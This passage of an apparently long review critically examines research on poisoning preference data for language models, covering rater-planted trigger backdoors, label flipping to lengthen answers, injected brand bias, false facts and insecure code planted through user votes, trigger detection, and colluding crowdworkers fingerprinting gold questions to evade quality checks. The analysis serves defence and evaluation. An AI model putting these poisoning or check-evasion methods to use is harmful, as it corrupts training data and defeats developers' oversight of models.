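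Raters who poison most of their work would be easy to catch. If each attacker poisoned only a tenth of their pairs, the group would have to supply half of the dataset to poison 5% of it, which would take 12 or 13 workers who each supply 4%. If the attack depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, the number needed also grows with the dataset, reaching 50,000 in a dataset of a million pairs.

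Rando and Tramèr say that rates this high are likely impractical. That judgment is reasonable for a large project with many raters, but less so for one that depends on a few workers who each label much of the data.

### What the experiment assumed

Rando and Tramèr assume that nobody checks the labels. If two honest raters also labeled a triggered pair and outvoted the attacker, the pair would stay in the dataset with the correct label and teach the reward model that the trigger makes no difference.

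They also assume that the developer reuses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, as Anthropic did. If PPO used a separate set of prompts, the trigger might never appear in them, in which case the language model would not be trained to respond to it.

The third assumption could make the attack look either weaker or stronger than it is. The answers in the dataset came from Anthropic's models, not from the Llama models under attack. In a live project, an attacker could adjust their prompts to the target model. But a developer who collected ratings in rounds would show the target model's worst answers to honest raters, who would mark them down.

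### Fewer pairs with DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to weaken the attack. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three language models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, using the same 42,537 pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO was about as robust as PPO, and the attack needed to poison roughly 4% to 5% of the data. With carefully chosen pairs, the paper reports that 0.5% was enough.

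To choose which pairs to poison, the experimenters first trained a model with DPO on the honest data. They then ranked every pair by how strongly this model favored the honest label and poisoned the ones at the top. The table shows how much more harmful the trigger made the replies, as measured by a reward model trained on honest data. All figures are for five passes through the training data.

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, chosen | 1%, chosen | 5%, random | 5%, chosen |
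|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 4.26 | 5.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.57 | 6.85 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Carefully choosing which examples to poison clearly made a difference at 0.5%, where random poisoning did almost nothing. But the effect at that rate was partial in all three models, and in Mistral and Gemma it became large only at 1%. On this measure, carefully chosen poisoning at 0.5% did not match random poisoning at 5% in any of the models.

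The best support for the 0.5% figure comes from tests on Llama 2 that used a different measure. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered replies from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the model engaged with a forbidden request without clearly prohibited content, and 4 means that such content appeared. After five passes, poisoning 212 chosen pairs produced an average rating of 3.42, while random poisoning produced 3.43 at 4% and 2.93 at 5%. After only two passes, the average for the chosen pairs was 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random poisoning.

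Few raters could choose pairs this way, because the method needs access to the whole dataset, as the theoretical attacks on DPO do, and a cleanly trained copy of the target model. A substitute model may not help: the top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, but Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, similarly selecting the pairs with the widest score gaps did not clearly improve the attack on reward models.

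An experiment that poisons pairs at random can seriously underestimate a well-informed attacker. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes three attacks on Llama 3 8B through fine-tuning data. With the model, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples the experimenters poisoned.

The trigger also helps the attacker because no honestly labeled pair contradicts it. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model harmful on all prompts without a trigger, they had to reverse about 25% of the labels, even with carefully chosen pairs.

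### Newer models and attacks on two stages

Sanderson and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama 3 8B and on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They judged success by reading the replies and counting how many complied with the harmful request. DPO was again easy to attack. With the smallest Qwen model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs at random led to 92.8% success, and 2% led to 100%. Pathmanathan and colleagues found a much higher threshold for random poisoning, so their older figures may not apply to newer models and training setups.

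PPO was harder to attack than in earlier experiments. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs produced almost no harmful replies when the supervised fine-tuning data was clean. Rando and Tramèr had poisoned both the supervised and preference data for simplicity, but wrote in a footnote that their attack also works when the supervised data is clean.

The two results are hard to reconcile, but the experiments differ in models, triggers and measures of success. Sanderson and colleagues also first trained their models on thousands of explicit refusals. Such a model probably writes few harmful answers, so a corrupted reward model has little to reinforce.

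Poisoning both the supervised data and the preference data made the PPO attack succeed on the larger models, but it still failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Clean PPO or clean DPO had seemed to remove a trigger planted during supervised fine-tuning, reducing the attack's success rate to nearly zero, but poisoned preference data brought the behavior back.

Poisoning both the supervised and DPO stages also reduced the number of poisoned preference pairs the attack needed. On the smallest Qwen model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate. Supervised poisoning alone, even at 4%, gave 0% after clean DPO. A developer who tests each data supplier's contribution separately could therefore approve two datasets that are dangerous together. But the attacker must be able to put the same trigger in both datasets, which a typical rater can't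 do.

### When a model learns the preference but not the behavior

DPO attacks don't always work so well. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the planted behavior was an unsolicited negative opinion about it. On new prompts about AI, the share of replies with such opinions rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B, but only from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

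The models had learned the poisoned labels. Pythia gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative on 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs before training and 98.7% after. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's loss may explain the result. The loss depends on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer less likely without making the chosen one common. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of one in a million and the other answer one in a thousand. If training cuts the second to one in ten million, the attacker's answer becomes the more likely of the two, but the model will still almost never write it. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target answer directly. In the group's 30 supervised experiments on various tasks,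 with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, attack success rates ranged from 82% to 100%.

These DPO results come from one run per model and don't involve jailbreaks, so they don't contradict the high success rates Sanderson and colleagues reported. But they show that a developer can't tell how dangerous a poisoned dataset is from the poisoning rate alone, or from how well the model has learned the labels.

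### A fixed share or a fixed number

All the thresholds above are percentages, but the theory left open whether planting a trigger takes a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of examples. If a fixed number is enough, collecting more honestly labeled data gives no protection.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents. About 250 in the pretraining data, from which a model first learns to predict text, were enough to plant a trigger that made the model produce gibberish. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments showed a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning. None of the paper's experiments tested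 preference pairs, reward models or PPO.

A trigger planted in pretraining can survive later training on human preferences. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. A prompt counted as showing the planted behavior if at least one of 32 attempts produced it. The behavior appeared on 22.5% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2% after direct preference optimization (DPO), and 20.0% after group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and below, it appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts after GRPO. Each setting had only one training run.

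None of the preference experiments described here kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed while changing the size of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model trained on 42,537 pairs with 212 poisoned ones, a number one rater could produce in a few days. It is unknown whether the same 212 would corrupt a reward model trained on a million pairs.

### Looking for poisoned pairs and planted triggers

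Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several filters on training data in which 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Filters based on unusual patterns in the model's internal representations or in each pair's gradient missed most of the poisoned pairs, as did removing the pairs with the highest loss. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had chosen carefully which pairs to poison, but it did poorly when the pairs were chosen at random. An attacker could therefore avoid this filter by choosing pairs at random, but would lose the benefits of careful selection.

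If poisoned pairs get into the training data, a developer can still search the finished model for a trigger. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models to encourage such work. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in which teams searched for the triggers in five poisoned language models. Leading entries compared how the models represented individual words, since a trigger word's representation in one model tended to differ noticeably from its representation in the others. A developer usually has no such set of near-identical models with different triggers. The contestants also knew that every model contained a trigger, while a developer wouldn't know whether there was one to find.

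*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained with 10% poisoned data. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A classifier using these features distinguished pairs with the trigger from pairs without it 92.7% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right only 54.3% of the time, close to guessing, when it used the model's raw activity.

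Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored the correct preference in 95.1% of the cases where the trigger had reversed it. With those features suppressed, the reward model kept 95.6% of its correct judgments on pairs without the trigger.

Both methods learned from examples that contained the known trigger. They could help a developer who already knows the trigger and wants to limit the damage, but someone looking for an unknown trigger would have no such examples. The tests also covered only the reward model, and repairing it after PPO doesn't change the language model it helped train.

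In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a multi-year US intelligence program that studied how to detect planted triggers in many kinds of AI model. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach. It works backward from a model's behavior to find an input that would activate the planted response. But they consider detection in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

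A successful search wouldn't prove that anybody had attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses by learning misleading shortcuts from honest data. Many aligned chatbots also have jailbreak phrases that nobody planted, so finding one is weak evidence against any rater. The evidence would be much stronger if the same phrase appeared in one rater's prompts, with the harmful answers marked as better.

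Removing a trigger is also difficult. Reese and colleagues say that existing methods can reduce the threat, but that developers can't be sure the model is clean afterward. It is safer to retrain from a version of the model saved before training on the poisoned data began.

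## Experiments that shift opinions, facts or code without a trigger

A trigger hides a planted behavior until someone types it. Some attackers would instead want a change that reaches every user, such as longer and costlier answers, praise for a company, a false fact or insecure code. These attacks leave no secret word for a developer to find, but anyone who uses the model can see the result.

### Longer answers from flipped labels

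*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who can only flip labels. The attack, RankPoison, aims to make a model give longer answers without making it noticeably less safe. Longer answers cost users more because companies often charge by the token (a word or piece of a word).

The experimenters used a dataset of about 330,000 pairs of answers, in which raters had marked the more harmless answer. RankPoison starts from the pairs in which raters marked the shorter answer. It keeps those whose two answers get almost equal scores from a cleanly trained reward model, up to 25% of the dataset. It then flips the labels of the pairs whose answers differ most in length, until it has flipped 5% of all the labels in the dataset.

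The experimenters then trained a reward model on the result and used it to train LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with PPO. For comparison, they flipped another 5% at random, again only among pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

| | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
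| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model prefers the safer answer | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer on average and harmful answers a third more common. Random label flips had less effect on length but nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. On a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, harmful answers rose from 4.7% to 5.4% with RankPoison and to 12.1% with random flips.

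The random flips resemble the work of a careless rater who sometimes picks the longer answer without reading either. In this experiment, a safety test of the finished model would have revealed such carelessness more clearly than the deliberate attack. A developer who tested only the reward model would have noticed neither, because its accuracy barely changed in either case.

RankPoison does less damage to safety because it flips labels only on pairs of answers with similar scores. Without that restriction, answers grew to 116 tokens and 16.7% of them were harmful. Choosing similar pairs probably also helps the attacker pass quality checks. If two answers' scores differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 55% of honest raters will prefer the higher-scoring one, so a flipped label looks like ordinary disagreement. Gold questions with obvious answers wouldn't cover such pairs.

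The attack requires flipping many labels. It failed at 1% and needed at least 3% to work. The 5% version takes about 16,500 flips if training uses all 330,000 pairs. The attack also assumes that the attacker can see the whole dataset. Raters who label a random tenth of it would see close calls amounting to only 2.5% of the dataset, so they couldn't flip 5% without flipping clearer cases. To flip only close calls, they would have to label at least 20% of the dataset, and more if they wanted to choose pairs by length. Labeling 20% would take five of the most prolific workers in a project like Anthropic's early one.

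Flipped labels can also change traits other than length. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks, the rate at which those marks appeared in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

### How best-of-N training amplifies a bias

Flipping labels usually can't make a model praise a particular company, because few existing answers mention that company. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies data injection, in which an attacker adds complete preference pairs to a public dataset that developers later use.

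They chose six targets: Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa. In separate experiments, they tried to make the model mention each target favorably or unfavorably. They had Google's PaLM 2 rewrite good answers to include the mention, which kept them similar to the originals.

One set of experiments added 2,000 such pairs to 43,835 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. Half of the added pairs ranked the planted answer above one that the original raters had rejected. In the rest, the worse answer was one that mentioned the target with the wrong sentiment. Without this second group, the reward model favored any mention of the target, including hostile mentions when the attacker wanted praise.

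The experimenters trained the language model with best-of-N instead of PPO. In each round, the language model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring answer. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The experimenters used $N = 32$, Google's FLAN-T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters as the language model, and a related model with 3 billion parameters as the reward model.

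A small bias can grow quickly under this procedure. Suppose 2% of a model's answers praise Pfizer and the reward model always ranks praise first. The chance that at least one of 32 answers contains praise is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or 48%, so almost half of the next round's training examples would praise Pfizer. If the model learned to praise Pfizer that often, nearly every prompt in the following round would produce at least one such answer.

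Real reward models are less consistent, but several of the experiments followed this course. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer mentioned the target with the intended sentiment. The experimenters had already fine-tuned the language model on data that included planted answers, so the first column of figures isn't a clean baseline.

| Target, sentiment and dataset | Before best-of-N | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
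|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, favorable, Anthropic | 11.6% | 72.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Pfizer, unfavorable, Anthropic | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Planned Parenthood, favorable, Anthropic | 12.1% | 67.4% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Planned Parenthood, unfavorable, Anthropic | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Pfizer, favorable, SHP | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Pfizer, unfavorable, SHP | 9.7% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
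| Coca-Cola, favorable, SHP | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

Praise was generally easier to plant than criticism, but criticism of Planned Parenthood reached 75%, and praise for Coca-Cola hardly spread on SHP, the dataset derived from Reddit.

Honest raters of Anthropic's data seem to have disliked unfavorable mentions, which is one likely reason for the asymmetry there. A clean reward model preferred an answer with a planted favorable mention to the original good answer 30.5% of the time, but one with an unfavorable mention only 13.9% of the time. An attacker trying to plant criticism of a company therefore had to shift the reward model's preferences further. After poisoning, the reward model preferred praise for Pfizer to the original answer 94.1% of the time and criticism 77.1% of the time. This gap matters more than it looks because a planted answer has to beat 31 others to be chosen. With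 one exception, attacks succeeded only when the poisoned reward model preferred the planted answer to the original at least 82.8% of the time.

Baumgärtner and colleagues count 18 of their 24 attacks as successful, but an attack only had to increase the intended mentions over the rounds and reach at least 10%. The strongest results would also be the easiest to notice. In one planted training example, the answer to a question about a major battle of the American Civil War was the Pfizer vaccine. A chatbot that did this in nearly every reply would soon be taken out of service. A vendor who wanted to influence opinion quietly would need mentions that appear only where they fit, which the researchers left for future work.

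### How much depends on the model and the target

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 language models with DPO and found very large differences between them. Their attack does use a trigger, the ordinary question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They altered 3% of the pairs in Anthropic's data so that the chosen answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration.

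Averaged over the four targets, the attack raised the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 81.9 points in Qwen1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, the increase was 67 points at 7 billion and 12 at 13 billion.

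The effect depended as much on the target as on the model. In Llama 3 8B, mentions of Trump rose by 86 points, while mentions of Tesla rose by 6. A test of one model with one target could therefore have produced almost any success rate, which is a good reason not to generalize from the FLAN-T5 results.

When Fu and colleagues replaced the ordinary question with "SUDO" as the trigger, Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 97 points instead of 6. A conspicuous trigger may make an attack much easier, so success rates from experiments that use one may be a poor guide to attacks that have to work on ordinary prompts.

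Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoning rate, both as fractions. They conclude that even a tiny amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. The formula suggests otherwise. It gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoning, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so nearly all of the effect comes at the upper end. Nor can a formula of this kind hold everywhere. The one for Trump in the same model gives 189% at a rate of 3%.

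A second test used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Fu and colleagues added the trigger to 5% of the pairs and labeled the answer that was worse on one quality as the better one. The helpfulness of triggered answers fell by 21 to 58 points on an independent reward model's scale, depending on the language model. This was a larger drop than for truthfulness, which fell by 2 to 20 points, or honesty, which fell by at most 12.

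### False facts from users' votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what an ordinary chatbot user could do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. They cited OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update as a sign that companies train on user feedback.

In this attack, the user gives the model a true sentence and a false one, asks it to pick one at random, and upvotes the false one when it appears. Random choice helps the attacker because the model must sometimes produce the false sentence for the user to upvote it, but if it always did, training couldn't make the sentence more likely.

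The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, the method for single votes. The training set had 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback. One false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. Before training, the model chose statements like this over correct ones in 5% of multiple-choice trials. Afterward, it chose them in 65% of trials, or 51% if the attacker's prompts had left out the question "What is a Wag?"

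The model chose false financial news more often, though its starting rate was also higher. The planted headlines included one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 stock index. The untrained model already chose such headlines 34% of the time, and 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 raised this to 80.7%. In another run, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate was still 73%.

The third target was code. A program that fetches data over a secure connection normally checks that it has reached the real server, but one setting turns this check off. After training, the model chose code with the check turned off in 53% of multiple-choice trials, and turned it off in 60% of its answers when asked to write the code itself. The resulting program still runs, so a user who tests only whether it works would not notice that an attacker on the network could intercept the data.

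In all these experiments, scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

### Where the effect of the votes runs out

The code result carried over to open answers, but the false facts mostly did not. In a multiple-choice trial, the model only has to prefer a false statement it is shown, while in an open answer it has to produce the statement itself. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news. False content appeared in open answers only in a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, where 16% of answers contained it.

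Wu and colleagues adapted PoisonBench's method to plant negative opinions about AI and saw a similar gap between a model preferring a planted answer and producing it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to plant than false facts because the model could already write such code and only had to be trained to prefer it, whereas the false facts contradicted what it had learned.

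The attacker's lack of access also explains part of the difference. Hillel and colleagues tested an attacker who could put examples directly into the training data, pairing a plain question with a false answer. With 200 such examples, the model gave the false answer in 93% of open responses. The attacker who could only vote used 5,000 examples to reach 16%. The votes taught the model to choose the false sentence when a prompt offered it, but this carried over poorly to prompts without that sentence.

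The training method also mattered. With DPO and the same poisoned data, the false claims about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice trials and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but the effect in multiple choice is much weaker. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but even an increase of 11 points would give only about 16%, far below KTO's 65%. Their conclusion that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the training method needs more evidence.

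The experiments were also simulations, in which scripts assigned the votes and no company filtered the attacker's input before training. Hillel and colleagues tested the random-choice prompts on OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave the false sentence 43% of the time, but this shows only that a stronger model follows such an instruction. They trained only models with about 7 billion parameters, and PoisonBench's results make it risky to guess how other models would respond.

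Their experiment on financial news varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately, and they concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for pretraining. But the clean examples were general conversations, few of which would have included anything about the stock index. On a subject that honest users often discuss and vote on, an attacker would probably need more poisoned votes as the number of honest votes grew.

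### Access, effort and visibility

The table compares the attacks by what the attacker controls, how much poisoned data they used and what might expose them.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Poisoned data | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels, with a view of the whole dataset | About 16,500 flips | Longer answers and somewhat more harmful ones |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole pairs, used in two stages of training | 2,000 pairs added to 43,835 | Mentions of the target in unrelated answers |
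| Fu and colleagues | The end of the prompt and the chosen answer | 3% of pairs | Mentions of the target after the trigger |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 200 votes for code, 5,000 for false facts in open answers | Repetitive prompts that contain the planted text |

The insecure-code attack looks like the most worrying case for a company that trains on votes. It took little access and about 200 votes, and it affected open answers. A user can run it without seeing anyone else's data, while RankPoison requires seeing the whole dataset.

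The attacker's votes are conspicuous, though, because the prompts in these experiments told the model what to write. A developer could discard votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt, but this would also remove some honest votes, such as those from people who ask a chatbot to correct their writing. The filter would work less well for code, where the prompt needs to name only one setting. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such a filter.

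### Defenses

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking the reward model's data from a different source than the supervised fine-tuning data. To test this, they had a clean reward model rank answers from the poisoned language models. It selected few answers with the planted mention after supervised fine-tuning or one round of best-of-N, but it selected them too once most answers contained the mention. The researchers didn't retrain a language model with the clean reward model, so the test doesn't show what a complete training run would produce.

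Filtering worked less well against flipped labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss, the share of longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%. But harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, perhaps because the filter also removed honest labels that were hard to learn. This kind of filter is weak against RankPoison, which tends to flip labels on pairs whose answers are nearly tied, because those flips change the loss very little.

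Changing the training loss helped somewhat in PoisonBench. On Llama 2 7B, the attack lowered helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 30.0 points under DPO and 22.7 under IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting. The version of DPO built for random label noise barely helped, with an average drop of 28.6 points. The trimming methods of Yang and colleagues target deliberate label flips, but their tests didn't measure whether models praised a brand or wrote insecure code.

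For some tasks, a developer can also avoid preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues point out that GRPO with rule-based rewards, such as checking whether an answer to a math problem is correct, gives a malicious rater no labels to corrupt. For code, the protection depends on what the rules check. A test that only confirms that a program fetches the right data would give full reward to the version with the security check turned off. Few rules could score whether an answer is fair to Pfizer, so training on questions of opinion will probably still rely on someone's judgment.

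## Studies of quality checks on real raters

The usual checks on raters each measure something narrower than honesty. For instance, a gold question tests whether a rater got one answer right, and an attention check tests whether the rater read one instruction. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary crowdworkers and survey takers. None of the studies below placed saboteurs among real preference raters, so they reveal much more about careless raters than about malicious ones.

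### Gold questions that workers can recognize

Someone has to work out the right answer to every gold question, so the people who commission labeling jobs write only a few and show them to many workers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed how a group of workers could exploit this reuse.

In this design, each worker's browser sends a fingerprint of every item to a shared server, which counts how often the item has appeared. Suppose a job has 2,000 ordinary items that need three labels each, plus 100 gold questions. Workers start with a quiz of ten gold questions, then get pages that each have nine ordinary items and one gold question. If everyone completes nine pages after the quiz, each gold question appears about 14 times, and no ordinary item appears more than three times. The server can then flag the items that are probably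 gold without having any of the answers.

Checco and colleagues tested this on the logs of two real jobs in which workers classified political sentences. The first log contained 29,594 labels from 336 workers, and 12.4% of its questions were gold, an unusually high share. The researchers replayed the log with simulated workers who gave the real workers' answers to flagged items and guessed on the rest.

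The simulated workers' average accuracy on gold questions stayed above 70%, the platform's cutoff for rejecting workers. When 4.4% of the questions were gold, or when each ordinary item received four labels instead of ten, they finished pages in about a fifth of the original time once the server had enough data. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), a shorter paper by the same researchers, reports this as an hourly wage up to five times higher. On the second log, which had 76,183 labels, the attack saved about half the time and lowered accuracy by 4%.

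These results assume that every worker takes part. If only 10% do, they know no more by the end of the job than a full group would after a tenth of the work, and they save almost no time. The simulated workers were also careless rather than malicious. A malicious group could reverse the labels on unflagged questions instead of guessing and get the same score on the gold questions.

Preference data may be easier for colluding raters to attack, because when each ordinary pair gets only one label, any pair that two of them both see is almost certainly a quality check.

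### What workers did with the tool

Checco and colleagues then tested a version of the tool with 244 workers from 46 countries, who had to decide whether clothing reviews mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. One group worked without the tool. Another saw a warning on every gold question. For a third group, the tool missed a third of the gold questions and flagged another third with low confidence.

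Workers with perfect warnings spent more time on the flagged items, but they still did the others properly and took about as long overall as workers without the tool. They averaged 87.3% accuracy, compared with 79.4% without the tool. On ordinary items alone, their accuracy was 89%, compared with 66%, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the first three pages. Workers with unreliable warnings did no better or worse than those without the tool.

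The tool may not have caused the improvement. Workers in a pilot run averaged 89.7% on the ordinary items, so the group without the tool did unusually badly. The workers also knew that the researchers had supplied the tool, and none of them had a reason to sabotage the labels. The experiment suggests that ordinary workers don't necessarily neglect items they believe nobody is checking, but it doesn't show what a malicious rater would do with the same information.

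The countermeasures were mostly expensive or ineffective. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add an estimated 54% to the cost of the job. Always serving the least-seen gold question changed accuracy by less than 2.5%. Collecting more labels for each ordinary item helped only a little.

In their mathematical model, relying on fewer, longer-serving workers weakened the attack, because new workers' quizzes expose many of the gold questions. But using fewer workers conflicts with the NCSC's advice to limit any one labeler's share of the data. The researchers didn't test what they considered the ideal solution, a supply of new gold questions that all look different to the fingerprinting software.

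### Gold questions for preference data

Gold questions are harder to write for preference comparisons because honest raters disagree on so many pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain. Experts can then review the selection. Among the 10% of pairs with the most certain predictions, the reward model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six public datasets tested.

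The company pays raters a basic wage plus a bonus if their answers to the gold questions pass a statistical test. More gold questions make the test more precise, but a rater who would pass comfortably can then ease off and still expect the bonus. As a result, the company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces this bound on the loss by a factor of about 2.4. If raters' effort were fixed, the test's errors would fall exponentially with $n$.

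Liu and colleagues tested realistic gold questions on 90 paid participants recruited through the research site Prolific. They compared these questions with pairs containing an explicit instruction, such as to choose the first answer. With both types, people who got every check right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than people who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the gold questions, which are harder to recognize as checks and test the same skill as the rest of the work.

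This is useful evidence about effort, but the underlying theory covers raters who range from guessing to full commitment, not malicious ones. A malicious rater who answers clear cases honestly would still earn the bonus. Using the clearest pairs as gold questions also does not check the close comparisons that RankPoison exploits.

Another approach is to tell workers about gold questions after they answer them. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tested five common ways of improving work on a task of drawing boxes around faces. Only immediate feedback on gold questions helped, and their best version improved accuracy by about 7%. Careless or confused workers do better with this feedback, but an attacker can use it to learn which items were checks.

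They also cite a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, which sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A rater with 6,400 labels would get 80 gold questions. By the earlier calculation of detection power, that is close to the number needed to notice someone guessing on 30% of pairs, but far below the 920 needed to notice someone reversing 5%.

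### Agreement checks and the word "malicious"

An agreement check measures how closely a rater conforms to the others. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) used one on labels for Reddit posts and comments. Eight Mechanical Turk workers marked each text as for Brexit, against it, or neither, and the majority choice became its label. In the best test batch, 79.8% of the workers' labels matched the majority, but only 74.6% and 71.0% did in the first two full batches.

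The researchers found that a few prolific workers were labeling without reading, either at random or by a fixed rule that saved effort. They labeled workers "malicious" if they agreed with the majority of other workers less than 25% of the time, and had those workers' texts labeled again. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%.

But labeling without reading is carelessness, and nothing in this description suggests that the workers wanted to distort the results. The choice of word matters because a company can offer a careless rater training or discard their recent work, but it should search everything a saboteur ever submitted.

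The 25% cutoff is also poorly suited to catching this behavior. Someone who picks one of three labels at random will match the majority about a third of the time and pass. In the final dataset, 77.9% of texts were "neither", so a worker who always chose that label would have agreed with the majority on roughly three-quarters of them. That exceeds the 50% agreement required for the researchers' list of trusted workers, which also required at least 20 earlier labels. A worker who always chose "pro-Brexit" would have agreed on about 5% and failed the 25% cutoff.

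Higher agreement doesn't prove that the new labels are better either, because replacing labels that differ from the majority raises agreement even if those labels were right. Pro-Brexit texts had the lowest agreement, and the researchers suggest that workers had seen too few examples to know the language. A worwho did know it could have been right but outvoted. An honest dissenter would probably stay above 25% but might miss the 50% needed for the trusted list. The researchers also discarded the texts with the most dissent, those on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed.

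The cutoff would work differently on preference pairs. If honest raters agree 73% of the time, a rater who reverses every label will agree with one honest rater on 27% of pairs and pass. The same rater would agree with the majority vote of seven honest raters only about 17% of the time and fail. Reliability models such as Dawid–Skene don't need a fixed cutoff.

### Asking the same question twice

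Repeated items measure whether raters give the same answer each time. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflects real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend testing whether answers are consistent over time, across different wordings and orders of presentation, and across related questions. They argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

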